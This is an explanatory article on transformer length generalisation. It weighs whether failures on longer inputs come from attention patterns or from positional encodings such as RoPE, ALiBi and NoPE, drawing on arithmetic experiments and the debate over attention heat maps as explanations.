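# Does length generalisation in transformers depend on correct attention patterns or on positional encodings?

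## Attention weights, positional encodings and length generalisation

A transformer is the type of neural network used in nearly all current language models. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or single characters) and, in most language models, produces new tokens one at a time. Transformers often do a task perfectly at the lengths they were trained on but fail on longer inputs, even when one simple rule covers every length. In *From Interpolation to Extrapolation*, Duan, Shi and Xu (2023) trained an ordinary transformer to add numbers of about six digits, and its accuracy dropped to almost zero on longer numbers.

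*Length generalisation*, also called extrapolation, is the ability to stay accurate on inputs longer than any in training. Some researchers attribute failures of length generalisation to the *positional encoding*, which represents each token's position. Duan and colleagues instead propose that a model generalises if it attends to the right tokens, and that the encoding is only a means to that end. Weighing these explanations requires knowing how a transformer computes attention and where position enters the calculation.

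### How attention works

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer as a network for machine translation. Inside the model every token is a vector, a list of numbers. An attention layer multiplies this vector by three learned matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value for each token. To compute the output at token i, the layer takes the dot product of token i's query with the key of each token j and divides it by √d, where d is the number of entries in a key. The result is the *attention logit* for that pair. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, which turns the logits into *attention weights*: non-negative numbers that sum to one. The output at token i is the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. With the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of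 three matrices Q, K and V, the whole calculation is

softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Queries and keys determine where the weight goes, and values determine what information the layer passes on. A layer can therefore put nearly all its weight on the right token while the model still gets the answer wrong, because a later step mishandles that information. Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, divide addition into finding the right digits and summing them with the carry. They attribute the main difficulty to finding the digits, since the summing involves the same small set of cases at any length.

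The original transformer ran eight of these calculations, called *attention heads*, in parallel in every layer, each with its own matrices. The layer joined the eight outputs and mixed them with one more matrix, and a small feed-forward network then processed each position separately. Only attention moves information between tokens.

In *self-attention*, the queries, keys and values all come from the same sequence. In *cross-attention*, the queries come from the decoder, which writes the output, and the keys and values come from the encoder, which reads the input. Duan and colleagues used a model with both an encoder and a decoder. Most large language models have only a decoder, and so only self-attention.

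A decoder must not use tokens that it has yet to produce. The *causal mask* prevents this by setting the logit of every later token to minus infinity before the softmax, so those tokens get a weight of exactly zero. The mask is the extreme case of an *attention bias*, a number added to a logit to favour or block attention between a pair of tokens.

### Reading a heat map

An attention heat map is a picture of one head's weights. Each row belongs to the token that is drawing information, each column to a token it can draw from, and colour shows the size of the weight. Take a four-token input, A B C D, and a task in which each token must attend to the one before it. Suppose the logit is 4 for the right token and 0 for every other token that the mask leaves open. The softmax then gives these weights, rounded to two places:

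| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **B** | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| **C** | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0 |
| **D** | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.02 |

The causal mask leaves the upper right half of the matrix empty. Token A has nothing before it, so it keeps all its weight on itself. The values 0.98, 0.96 and 0.95 form a line just below the main diagonal. This line is bright on a heat map where lighter colours mean more weight, as in those published by Duan and colleagues. The values along it fall slightly even though the logits stay the same, because each additional token takes a small share of the weight, an effect known as attention dilution.

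If every token attends to the first one, the attention map shows a vertical stripe in the first column. In a cross-attention map, the rows are output steps and the columns are input tokens, so copying a string appears as a line along the main diagonal and reversing it appears as a line along the opposite diagonal.

A *correct attention pattern* puts the largest weight on the tokens the task's rule needs at each step. That weight must also be large enough, because a token can have the largest weight in its row and still contribute too little to the weighted sum.

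### How position enters the model

The attention formula does not include token order. Li (2026) shows in *Position Encoding in Transformers* that shuffling the input tokens of an unmasked layer shuffles the outputs in the same way and changes nothing else. So each word would get the same output vector in "dog bites man" as in "man bites dog". Designers therefore add position explicitly, at different points in the calculation.

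The oldest approach adds a position vector to each token's vector before the first layer. GPT-2 and GPT-3 learned these position vectors during training and stored them in a table with one row per position. Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, point out that rows for positions past the training length never affect the training loss, so training never adjusts them to the task. They trained a one-layer, one-head model to copy the token just before the last one, on sequences of 8 to 16 tokens. With learned position vectors, the model was perfect at those lengths but only about 7% accurate on longer sequences, where guessing would give 5%.

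Vaswani and colleagues preferred to generate the vectors with a formula. Entry 2i of the vector for position p is sin(p/10000^(2i/D)), entry 2i+1 is the cosine of the same quantity, and D is the length of the vector. Li compares each sine and cosine pair to a clock hand, with fast hands separating neighbouring positions and slow hands separating distant ones. The formula works for any position, and Vaswani and colleagues hoped that it would let the model handle longer sequences. *Train Short, Test Long* (Press, Smith and Lewis, 2021) found that it helped little with this. Their language model, trained on 512 tokens at a time, began to predict text less well some 50 tokens past that length. The formula can supply a vector for position 600, but the learned matrices were never trained on it.

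Both kinds of added vector combine position with content before the first layer, so queries, keys and values all contain positional information. The next three methods modify only the attention logits, in every layer, and leave the token vectors unchanged.

- **T5 relative bias.** The language model T5, which *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) presents, adds a learned number to each logit according to the distance between the two tokens. Each head has 32 such numbers. Each covers a range of distances, the ranges widen as distance grows, and all distances beyond 128 tokens share one number.
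- **ALiBi.** Press and colleagues subtract a penalty that grows in proportion to distance. The slope is fixed before training and differs by head. With eight heads the slopes run 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on down to 1/256. At ten tokens' distance the steepest head loses 5 from its logit and the shallowest about 0.04.
- **RoPE (rotary position embedding).** Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, encode position as a rotation. The method groups the entries of each query and key into pairs, treats each pair as a point in the plane, and turns it through an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different speed for each pair.

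RoPE rotates the query at position m to R(mθ)q and the key at position n to R(nθ)k, where R(a) is a rotation through the angle a. Their dot product is qᵀR(mθ)ᵀR(nθ)k. Undoing one rotation and applying the other leaves only the difference, so this equals qᵀR((n−m)θ)k, which depends on position only through the offset n−m. The same query and key therefore get the same logit at positions 3 and 5 as at positions 103 and 105. Unlike ALiBi, RoPE does not guarantee that attention fades with distance, because rotations are periodic.

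RoPE is now the dominant positional encoding, used by most of the recent models in Li's August 2026 list of published model designs. Kimi K3 is an exception. It has no explicit positional encoding, but one of its attention mechanisms processes the sequence recursively and so captures token order.

The last option, *NoPE*, is to train an ordinary transformer with no positional encoding. Without a mask, such a model would treat its input as an unordered bag of words. A causal mask gives it information about order, because the third token can draw on three tokens and the tenth on ten. In *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023) proved that the first layer can recover each token's absolute position from this and that later layers can then work out relative distances. But a single NoPE head is limited, as *Round and Round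 We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) shows with a start marker followed by the same token twice. The two identical tokens have identical keys, so the last token must give both the same weight, and neither can get more than half. That head therefore cannot produce the bright line in the four-token example, whereas a single RoPE head can.

Han, Chai and Wang (2026), in *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention*, write the attention logit as the sum of a term that depends on the two tokens' content and a term that depends on their positions. This describes the T5 bias and ALiBi exactly but RoPE only roughly, because RoPE rotates vectors that already carry content. The softmax is applied to the sum, so either term can outweigh the other, and the positional encoding alone does not determine the attention pattern.

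### How researchers score it

Researchers usually test length generalisation by training a model on inputs up to some length and testing it on longer ones. Kazemnejad and colleagues trained on lengths 1 to 20 and tested on lengths 1 to 40. They measured *exact-match accuracy*, which counts an answer as correct only if every token is right.

Exact match is a strict measure, especially for long answers. If a model gets each token right 99% of the time, independently, it produces a flawless 6-token answer 94% of the time and a flawless 60-token answer 55% of the time. Exact-match accuracy can therefore fall with length even if per-token accuracy stays the same. Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*, avoid this problem by scoring one token at a time and supplying the correct earlier tokens at each step (teacher forcing). Press and colleagues used perplexity,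 which measures how poorly a model predicts running text, but Kazemnejad and colleagues warn that it does not always track performance on actual tasks.

Papers also set different thresholds for success, so the same model could pass by one standard and fail by another. Duan and colleagues call generalisation "complete" only if a model keeps at least 99% accuracy at ten times the training length, measured in digits of one operand rather than in tokens. Zhou and colleagues report more than 98% accuracy on 100-digit addition after training on up to 40 digits, or 2.5 times the training length, but this is the best of ten training runs, which varied widely.

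A longer input contains positions that were not in the training data, and it may also put related tokens further apart than the training data did. Nevermann and Gros separate these two effects by keeping the input at 256 tokens and varying only the gap between a string and the place where the model must repeat it. They call success at gaps not used in training *distance generalisation*.

### Where the needed token stands

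The *offset* is the distance from the current token back to the token it must attend to. In some tasks it is the same at every length. For the previous-token task, Han and colleagues write the rule as t(i) = i − 1, where t(i) is the position that token i must attend to. A model that learns this rule from short inputs can apply it unchanged to long ones, provided its encoding can express the rule. Encodings differ in which offsets they can express. Singh and colleagues found that their one-head model with ALiBi could retrieve the token one step back, with about 97% accuracy, but not the token two steps back, because a penalty that only grows with distance cannot single out a token when another is nearer.

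When a model copies a string straight after the original, the distance from each copied letter to its source equals the string's length, so it is three places for ABC and 50 for a string of 50 letters. Reversing a string is worse because the distance changes at every step, going from 1 to 3 to 5 for ABC. If a head's positional score depends only on distance and has one highest peak, that peak stays at the same distance whatever the input length. Han and colleagues prove that a single head of this kind, using position alone, can generalise a fixed offset to longer inputs but not copying or reversing. Training on strings of up to ten letters gives the head no examples of attending twenty places back.

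When a model attends to the first token, the distance also grows with sequence length, but the token's absolute position stays the same. Learned position vectors handle this case well because training sequences of every length use the vector for the first position.

Attention can sometimes find information by matching content, regardless of position. If a text states where Maria lives and a later question asks about her, the model can find the answer by matching the name, however many sentences lie between. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (2025) gives a test that separates this kind of search from search by position. When the earlier tokens are shuffled, the logits of a *positional head* stay with the positions, while those of a *symbolic head* move with the tokens. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues,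 2026) compares the two using puzzles with the same structure. In one, a number gives how many places to jump back, and in the other, a letter gives which earlier letter to find. Models solved the letter puzzle on much longer inputs than the number puzzle. Content matching can still weaken on longer inputs, where attention may be spread over more tokens or several tokens may match instead of one, but it does not depend on distances absent from training.

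How a task is written can move it from one of these groups to another. In ordinary addition, the matching digits of the two numbers are further apart when the numbers are longer. Zhou and colleagues found that models trained on 10-digit sums often added digits next to the correct ones on 11-digit sums. They therefore adopted index hints, an earlier idea that labels each digit with a letter, so that 42 + 39 becomes a4b2 + a3b9. The model can then pair digits by matching their letters. Without the hints, none of the positional encodings they tried generalised to longer sums.

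## The claim that the right attention is what matters

Duan and colleagues claim that transformers generalise because they attend to the right tokens. To support this claim, they tested four arithmetic tasks: adding one to a number (the successor task), adding two numbers, multiplying a number by a single digit, and parity, which asks whether a binary string contains an odd number of ones.

### The argument

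The correct attention pattern for the successor task is easy to work out. The model writes its answer from the last digit to the first. For each digit, it needs the matching input digit and the output digit it has just written, which it uses to decide whether to carry. On a heat map, this pattern appears as a line along the opposite diagonal in cross-attention and a line just below the main diagonal in self-attention. Duan and colleagues trained an ordinary transformer on numbers of about six digits and found these lines up to the training length but not beyond it, and accuracy collapsed at the same point.

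Unfamiliar position vectors could have disrupted attention and the rest of the network at once, so this coincidence does not show that the bad attention caused the errors. Duan and colleagues therefore imposed the correct pattern by adding a bias of minus infinity to every attention logit outside a narrow window around the tokens the rule needs. For addition and multiplication, they also rearranged the input so that digits the model must combine were next to each other. They numbered positions in a repeating cycle of three, so that long inputs used only position numbers seen in training. With these changes, models trained on six digits kept 100% accuracy at 60 digits on all four tasks.

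Duan and colleagues then removed the positional encoding and kept the window. Accuracy at 60 digits was still 100% on successor and parity, 99.35% on addition and 98.31% on multiplication. They also note that no known encoding or bias generalises well on every task, and conclude that encodings and attention biases are "just means" of getting the right attention. They limit this conclusion to the tasks they studied, and do not expect their methods to work directly on the more complex tasks that large language models face.

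### Four claims

The argument combines four claims, and evidence for one is not always evidence for the others.

- **Sufficiency:** a model that attends correctly on long inputs also answers them correctly.
- **Necessity:** a model that answers long inputs correctly must be attending correctly.
- **Dispensability:** a model can generalise without an explicit positional encoding.
- **Attention-only action:** the encoding affects the output only by changing the attention weights.

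Forcing the right attention pattern on a model tests whether that pattern is enough for length generalisation. The claim gains support if accuracy on long inputs recovers, and is false if the model still fails. For the right pattern to be enough, the rest of the network must also work as well on long inputs as on short ones. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) gives a reason to expect this. The feed-forward network handles each position separately, so it computes the same function at any length, provided that attention keeps delivering the same kind of input.

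Whether correct attention is sufficient also depends on how much weight counts as correct. Singh and colleagues trained a one-head RoPE model to copy the previous token. Its average attention peaked on the right token at every length they tested, yet accuracy fell from 100% on 12 tokens to 83% on 48 because the weight on that token shrank. This result would refute sufficiency if a correct pattern only had to put the most weight on the right token. It doesn't, because that weight must also be large enough. The threshold for "enough" has to be chosen in advance, for example from the weights at training lengths, because judging it by whether the answer is right would make the claim true by definition.

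The correct attention pattern would not be necessary for length generalisation if a model answered long inputs correctly without it. Such a case is hard to identify, because a task may allow several procedures, each with different tokens to attend to. For example, the majority task asks whether a binary string has more ones than zeros. Every token counts equally, so a head can solve the task by spreading its weight evenly, which on a heat map would look like a failure to find anything. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, found that small transformers learned this task and generalised to longer strings, although theories in which each head picks out a single token predict that it is hard.

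A model can compute parity in two ways. Duan and colleagues had their model write a running answer, so each step needed only the next input bit and the previous result, whereas a model that gives only the final answer must take every bit into account. Heads can also perform a task jointly. Singh and colleagues found that a two-head model solved a retrieval task perfectly, but they could not trace the choice of token to either head alone. One attention heat map without the expected line is therefore weak evidence that the pattern is unnecessary. A better test is to disrupt the supposedly correct pattern in a model that generalises and see whether its accuracy falls.

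Duan and colleagues' experiments without a positional encoding are weaker evidence that encodings are dispensable than they seem. Position determines which tokens the window lets the model attend to, so these models do have position information, although Duan and colleagues describe them as working without any. If a positional encoding can be a signal built into the logits, as it is in ALiBi, then the window is one too. The experiments do show that a model can do without position vectors when a mask restricts which tokens it can attend to.

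Decoder-only models with no positional encoding (NoPE), which can get position information only from the causal mask, are a cleaner test. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that these models generalised better than models with explicit encodings on a set of reasoning-like tasks. But NoPE models also fail on long inputs, and *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (2024) links these failures to heads that begin to spread their weight over more tokens. Removing the encoding therefore does not guarantee the right attention. The claim that explicit encodings are dispensable would fail for a task on which models with an explicit encoding generalised and NoPE models did not, even with enough layers to work out positions from the mask.

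### Whether the encoding acts only through attention

For RoPE, ALiBi and the T5 bias, the attention-only claim follows from the design, because they change only the logits. The output of a head at token i is

y_i = Σ_j A_ij W_V x_j

where A_ij is the attention weight from token i to token j, x_j is the vector of token j, and W_V is the matrix that produces the values. Position affects A_ij and nothing else. If a researcher fixed every attention weight in every layer, switching from RoPE to ALiBi would not change the output at all. García-Castellanos, Weiler and Bekkers (2026), in *RoVE*, call the values in RoPE "position-blind", because a token passes on the same information however far away the receiving token is.

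Position vectors added to the tokens work differently. In the notation of Ke, He and Liu (2020), in *Rethinking Positional Encoding in Language Pre-training*, the input to the first layer is x_j = w_j + p_j, the sum of a word vector and a position vector. The values therefore carry position too:

y_i = Σ_j A_ij W_V w_j + Σ_j A_ij W_V p_j

Even if token i correctly puts all its attention weight on token j, the output is W_V w_j + W_V p_j, which carries the token's position as well as its content. If j is position 600 and training stopped at 512, the feed-forward network receives a positional component that never occurred in training. Positional information also bypasses attention through residual connections, which add the input of each part of a transformer layer to its output, so p_i passes directly into the first feed-forward network and on to later layers.

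One of Duan and colleagues' results may be an example. When they combined the window with the original sine and cosine vectors, the model was 100% accurate on six-digit addition and 0% accurate on ten-digit addition. Without the vectors, the windowed model scored 99.81% at ten digits. They attributed the failure to "some bad interaction" between the encoding and the window.

The unfamiliar vectors may have shifted weight to the wrong token, since the window blocks distant tokens but lets the model divide its weight freely among the few that remain. In that case, the failure would not count against sufficiency. Or the weights may have been right and the vectors may have disrupted the values or the feed-forward layers, which would count against both sufficiency and the attention-only claim. Numbering positions in a repeating cycle restored 100% accuracy, but that would fix either problem. Measuring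 the weights inside the failing model's window would help to show which happened.

An encoding can also use relative distance and still act outside the attention weights, by changing the values. In *Self-Attention with Relative Position Representations*, Shaw, Uszkoreit and Vaswani (2018) added learned distance vectors to the keys and, separately, to the values. They measured English-to-German translation with BLEU, which scores overlap with human translations. The model scored 12.5 with no position information, 25.8 with distance in the keys, 25.3 with distance in the values, and 25.8 with both. Position in the values was therefore redundant in this task rather than useless, although Duan and colleagues cite this work as showing that it is not very useful. These scores measure translation quality, not length generalisation.

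García-Castellanos and colleagues kept RoPE's formula for the attention logits but also rotated the values, so that what a token passes on depends on its offset. They trained language models with 354 million parameters on sequences of 1,024 tokens and tested them on longer ones. At 2,048 tokens, perplexity was 293 with ordinary RoPE and 134 with rotated values, both much worse than the score of about 16 that each model got at the training length. Rotated values still did better when the researchers applied YaRN, a method that rescales RoPE's rotations for longer inputs. At 4,096 tokens, perplexity with YaRN was 49 with ordinary RoPE and 18 with rotated values.

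So what passes through the values may affect length generalisation too. The experiment does not isolate that effect, because the two models were trained separately and may have learned different attention weights. Its result conflicts with what Press and colleagues suspected, that keeping position out of the values might help models extrapolate. However, the rotated values depend only on offset, whereas added vectors bring in absolute positions that training may never have covered.

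In some recent designs, the positional encoding affects the values as well as the attention pattern. García-Castellanos and colleagues note that DeepSeek-V4, a large language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, uses shared keys and values, so RoPE's rotation of the keys also rotates the values. DeepSeek corrects for this by rotating the output back.

### What the encoding decides

Press and colleagues attribute the failure to the positional encoding. When they changed only the position method in their 512-token language model, predictions kept improving for up to 200 tokens past the training length with RoPE, and for up to 600 with the T5 bias. Altabaa and colleagues also report that the encoding strongly affects whether small transformers generalise, and that different tasks need different encodings. Duan and colleagues similarly observe that no single encoding suits every task, but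 they give this as a reason to work on attention directly.

The encoding can have such large effects because it helps to determine which attention patterns a head can learn and carry over to longer inputs. Some encodings rule out a pattern, as ALiBi does with attending to the token two steps back. In other cases the head can produce the pattern, but training does not find it. Han and colleagues prove that a head with sine and cosine vectors can be set up to attend to the previous token at every length. But when they fitted the positional part of such a head on 20 positions, they got a different solution, which picked the right token for 45% of the new positions on sequences of 60 tokens and 34% on sequences of 128 tokens.

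An attention pattern that works at training lengths may fail at longer ones, as with learned position vectors. *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers* (2023) attributes such failures to position encodings unlike any seen in training. It proposes giving each training sequence random positions, sorted in increasing order, from a range larger than the longest test length.

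Attention and encoding can also fail together. Opper, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) argue in *TRA* that the softmax never removes irrelevant tokens completely, and that a learned positional bias can raise their weight at distances not seen in training, even when their content scores very low. Content can also make up for a poor encoding. Han and colleagues found that models generalised on a task they could solve by matching tokens, although relying on position alone would have failed completely.

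These findings are compatible with Duan and colleagues' experiments because attention is partly an effect of the encoding. The encoding, the token content and the training together determine the logits, which determine the attention weights. A better encoding may raise accuracy by correcting the attention, so Press and colleagues' comparison does not show that attention is unimportant. Duan and colleagues' success with a forced window does not show that the encoding is unimportant either, because they already knew which tokens the window should include. In ordinary training, the model has to find a pattern that still works at unseen lengths, and the encoding strongly influences whether it does.

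To separate the effects of attention patterns and positional encodings, researchers would have to vary one while holding the other fixed. If models with identical attention weights but different encodings gave different answers, the encodings would be affecting the output through something other than attention. If correcting the attention weights restored accuracy without any change to the encoding, the failure would have been in attention.

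Duan and colleagues also devised *attention bias calibration*, which does not require knowing the correct pattern beforehand. It takes an ordinary model that works on short inputs, averages its attention along straight lines in the matrix, extends the strong lines to longer inputs, and trains a new model with the result as a bias. The method reached 99.8% accuracy on 60-digit addition, but it cannot solve parity because the ordinary model never learns parity, even at short lengths. It also assumes that a line found in short inputs continues straight in longer ones, which is an assumption about position. Duan and colleagues point out that, for lines parallel to the main diagonal, the bias depends on the distance between tokens, just as in the relative encoding of Shaw and colleagues.

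## Observation: attention heat maps of models that fail on longer inputs

Duan and colleagues arrived at their claim by looking at heat maps from the last decoder layer of the models that failed on longer numbers.

### The successor and addition maps

Their successor example is the 20-digit input 03611451449241919819. The answer is 03611451449241919820, which the model writes in reverse, starting with 0, 2, 8, 9, 1, 9. With n input digits, output digit i depends on input token n − i + 1 and output digit i − 1.

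| Output step | Digit to write | Input token needed | Output token needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20th (a 9) | none |
| 2 | 2 | 19th (a 1) | 1st (a 0) |
| 3 | 8 | 18th (an 8) | 2nd (a 2) |
| 6 | 9 | 15th (a 9) | 5th (a 1) |
| 7 | 1 | 14th (a 1) | 6th (a 9) |

Each row of the map is one step, with later steps lower down. The needed input token moves one column to the left at each step, which produces the anti-diagonal (top right to bottom left) in cross-attention. The needed output token's column number is always one less than the row number, which produces the line below the main diagonal in self-attention.

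The model's attention maps have both lines for the first six output digits, up to the hundred-thousands place. The lines disappear at the same point where the answer goes wrong, after the sixth digit. Almost all the training numbers had six digits or fewer, and under 5% had seven.

The arithmetic in this example strengthens the case that faulty attention causes the error. The only carry goes from the first digit to the second. From the third digit on, the model just has to copy the input digits in reverse order. The seventh digit therefore needs no sum, only the right input token, so the natural explanation is that the model failed to find that token.

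For addition, Duan and colleagues show the attention maps of two heads on 078114514+0241919810. Computing each output digit requires one digit from each number, and one head attends to the first number while the other attends to the second. Both heads attend to the correct digits up to the training length, but not beyond it. Anyone who saw only one of these maps would think that the model ignored the other number.

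The calibration method described earlier gives a fuller view of the last layer because it averages the weights of all eight cross-attention heads over many inputs of training length. When the task was addition, three heads followed the first number and five followed the second. When it was multiplication by a single digit, one head attended to that digit, most attended to the long number and the multiplication sign, and one had no line strong enough for the method to detect.

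### Adding many numbers, with and without a scratchpad

In two-number addition, each step depends on the same count of tokens however long the numbers are, but that count grows when the model must add more numbers. In *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count*, Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024) trained decoder-only models on sums of 2 to 10 numbers with 1 to 10 digits each, and tested them on sums of more and longer numbers.

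To write the last digit of 057+048+096, a model needs the 7, the 8 and the 6 at once, and with eleven numbers it needs eleven digits. A *scratchpad*, intermediate working that the model writes before its answer, keeps this count from growing. Cho and colleagues had their models write the running total after each number, lowest digit first: 000, 750, 501, 102. Each digit of a new total then depends on at most one digit of the previous total and one digit of the next number, plus any carry. For example, the first digit of 102 depends only on the 5 from 501 and the 6 from 096.

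Cho and colleagues ran trained models on 1,000 sums of eleven 11-digit numbers, averaged the attention matrices, and blacked out weights below 0.01. In a model with a scratchpad, each head attended to a small, fixed number of tokens at most steps. A short anti-diagonal showed attention to the number the model was adding, because that number runs from its highest digit to its lowest, while the total runs from lowest to highest. A long diagonal showed attention to the previous total, which runs in the same direction as the new one. In a model without a scratchpad, the rows for the answer had eleven anti-diagonals, one for each number.

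These maps support the idea that a scratchpad reduces the number of tokens each step must attend to, but the comparison was not controlled, because the two models also differed in size and positional encoding. The model with the scratchpad had one layer and four heads and used Position Coupling, which gives the same position number to digits that belong together. The model without it had six layers and eight heads and used FIRE, which adds a learned function of distance to the attention logits.

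Even when the number of tokens is fixed, their positions vary, because the distance back to the previous total grows with the length of the numbers. The accuracy results are consistent with this. Models with a scratchpad but only FIRE or no positional encoding failed completely on 13 numbers of 13 digits, while a two-layer model with a scratchpad and Position Coupling kept a median exact-match accuracy of at least 90% on every size up to 30 numbers of 30 digits.

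The map without the scratchpad also complicates Duan and colleagues' account. The model was given eleven numbers of eleven digits, which is more numbers, and longer ones, than it saw in training, yet the map has a line for every number. Cho and colleagues report near-zero exact-match accuracy for such models outside the training range, so here the attention looks right but the answer is still wrong. The weights may have been too small, since eleven tokens that share a row equally get about 9% each. The map is also an average over 1,000 sums, which may hide occasional misses. Or the rest of the network may have failed to add eleven digits, which it never had to do in training.

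### What a heat map leaves open

The model that Duan and colleagues studied has 48 self-attention heads and 48 cross-attention heads in its decoder, and the published maps of its failures show only a few of them, each on a single input. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) criticises this kind of analysis for "cherry-picking" heads without establishing that they are representative. Looking up the same head in a second model does not solve the problem. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) compared copies of small language models that differed only in their random starting weights. Heads that attend to the previous token emerged at about the same point in training in every copy, but often in different places in the network.

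A map of one head may also miss tokens that the computation needs. For the inputs 100 and 199, the input digit at the third output step is 1 and the previous output digit is 0, but the correct outputs are 1 and 2 respectively. The model has to distinguish a 0 that came from a 0 from one that came from a 9 plus a carry. The tokens on the two bright lines are the same for both inputs, so the information must come from another token or from an earlier layer. The window that Duan and colleagues later imposed includes the neighbouring input digits, which are enough to tell the two cases apart.

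The disturbed attention may not be what causes the wrong digits. Unfamiliar positions could disturb attention and the rest of the network together, as noted earlier, or the error could come first. The model feeds each digit it writes back into its input, so one wrong digit changes the queries for every later step and could scramble the later rows of the heat map. Supplying the correct earlier digits at each step would rule this out. The last layer also depends on the output of the five layers below it, so a break that is visible there may have started lower down.

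A clean line through repeated digits on an attention map is evidence that the head used position in some form, but it does not show how. The successor input contains six 1s, and a head that matched digits by identity alone would have spread its weight over all of them. A head that produced such a line could have computed distance, counted from the end of the input, or matched labels that an earlier layer had written into the token vectors. In the models with Position Coupling, a head can produce a diagonal just by matching equal position numbers, which is closer to a search by content. These mechanisms look alike at training lengths and may behave differently beyond them. The shuffling test for positional and symbolic heads can tell some of them apart.

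### Does attention explain a prediction?

Researchers in language processing argued about heat maps for years before anyone applied them to length generalisation. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained recurrent networks with an attention layer on tasks such as classifying film reviews as positive or negative. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

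Jain and Wallace found that attention weights did not reliably match another measure of importance, and that changing the weights did not reliably change the prediction. On IMDb film reviews, the rank correlation between attention weights and a gradient-based measure of importance was about 0.37, where 1 means perfect agreement. They also searched for weights as different as possible from the learned ones that left the prediction almost unchanged, and often found them. In one negative review, the learned weights highlighted "waste", but the model gave the same score of 0.01 with weights that highlighted "was" instead.

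Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that no trained model had produced these alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen them separately for each input, which leaves a great deal of freedom when a review has 179 words and the output is a single number. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that the existence of another possible explanation does not make the first one false.

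Wiegreffe and Pinter then found that, on two of the news datasets, models with equal weight on every word did almost as well as models with learned attention (F1 scores of 0.960 and 0.964 on one of them), so those tasks could not be used to test whether attention explains anything. Next they trained whole models to match an ordinary model's predictions while attending differently. This worked, though the differences were less extreme than Jain and Wallace had found. When they fed the resulting weights to a simpler network that read each word in isolation, it scored 0.700 on the film reviews, against 0.905 with ordinary attention weights. The ordinary weights therefore contained information about which words matter. They concluded that attention can give a plausible account of a prediction, but that anyone who wants the one faithful account should be cautious.

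Attention heat maps are more trustworthy for arithmetic than for film reviews. Jain and Wallace found that altering the attention changed the prediction when a few words decided the answer, as in medical records of patients with diabetes. In arithmetic, a few digits decide each output digit. Their recurrent networks also mixed the whole text into every word's vector before applying attention, so moving the weight to another word lost little information. With a simpler encoder that did not mix words, the correlation on the film reviews rose from 0.37 to 0.65. By this reasoning, the one-layer model of Cho and colleagues has the most trustworthy map, because a weight on a token there is a weight on that digit alone. The self-attention maps from the sixth decoder layer of the Duan model are less trustworthy, because five layers have already mixed the tokens.

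Even in a one-layer model, weight is only part of a token's influence. Kobayashi and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* that the length of the value vector matters too. A token with weight 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.09, while a token with weight 0.1 and a value vector of length 5 contributes one of length 0.5. In the language model BERT, the token that separates two passages gets very large weights, but they found that its value vectors were short exactly where its weights were large, so it contributed little.

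Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, add direction, because vectors that point in opposite directions cancel. They score token j's contribution to the head's output at token i as

c_ij = α_ij × (‖v_j‖ / ‖o_i‖) × cos(o_i, v_j)

where v_j is the token's value vector after the head's output matrix, o_i is the output, and the cosine measures how closely the two point the same way. The scores in a row sum to one, like attention weights, but can be negative. To test the measure, Cunningham and Cirone removed the tokens that it ranked highest or lowest in four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and recorded how much worse the models predicted text. Of the four measures they compared, raw attention weights identified the important tokens worst.

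According to *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, the first token often gets the largest weight in 98% of the heads of LLaMA and similar large language models, although it has little meaning. Such tokens are called *attention sinks*. The weight on the multiplication sign in the Duan model may be a small example. That model was trained on only one task, so the sign was the same in every input and could not help it choose a digit, except perhaps by marking where the number ended.

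Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, review the dispute and treat heat maps as a source of hypotheses that need a causal test. They cite Michel and colleagues, who removed BERT's 144 heads one at a time and found that most contributed very little. A clear line on a heat map may therefore belong to a head the model hardly needs.

### One task, many maps

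In these arithmetic tasks, the rule suggests which tokens the model should attend to. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, studied a task where the expected attention pattern seems just as obvious, but found that models rarely learned that pattern. The task uses a *bounded Dyck language*, which consists of strings of correctly matched brackets of several types, with a limit on how deeply they nest. To predict a closing bracket, a person would look for the last unmatched open bracket, so one would expect a heat map to show a bright cell there.

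Wen and colleagues trained small two-layer models on strings shorter than 28 brackets, with two bracket types and up to four levels of nesting. All of the models predicted the final closing bracket with at least 97% accuracy, but most did not show the expected attention pattern. The maps also varied greatly between training runs that differed only in their random starting weights. The summed squared difference between two maps, averaged over 40 runs, was 2.20 with a positional encoding and 2.27 without one, compared with 2.85 for completely random maps.

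They also proved what such a model needs to work at every length, assuming that its first layer passes on only each bracket's type and depth. A matched pair has no effect on which bracket may come next, so its two brackets' contributions to the attention output must cancel. If they don't, a long enough run of matched pairs will outweigh the one open bracket that matters. Many attention patterns satisfy this condition, including one that spreads weight evenly over all tokens and uses no positional encoding.

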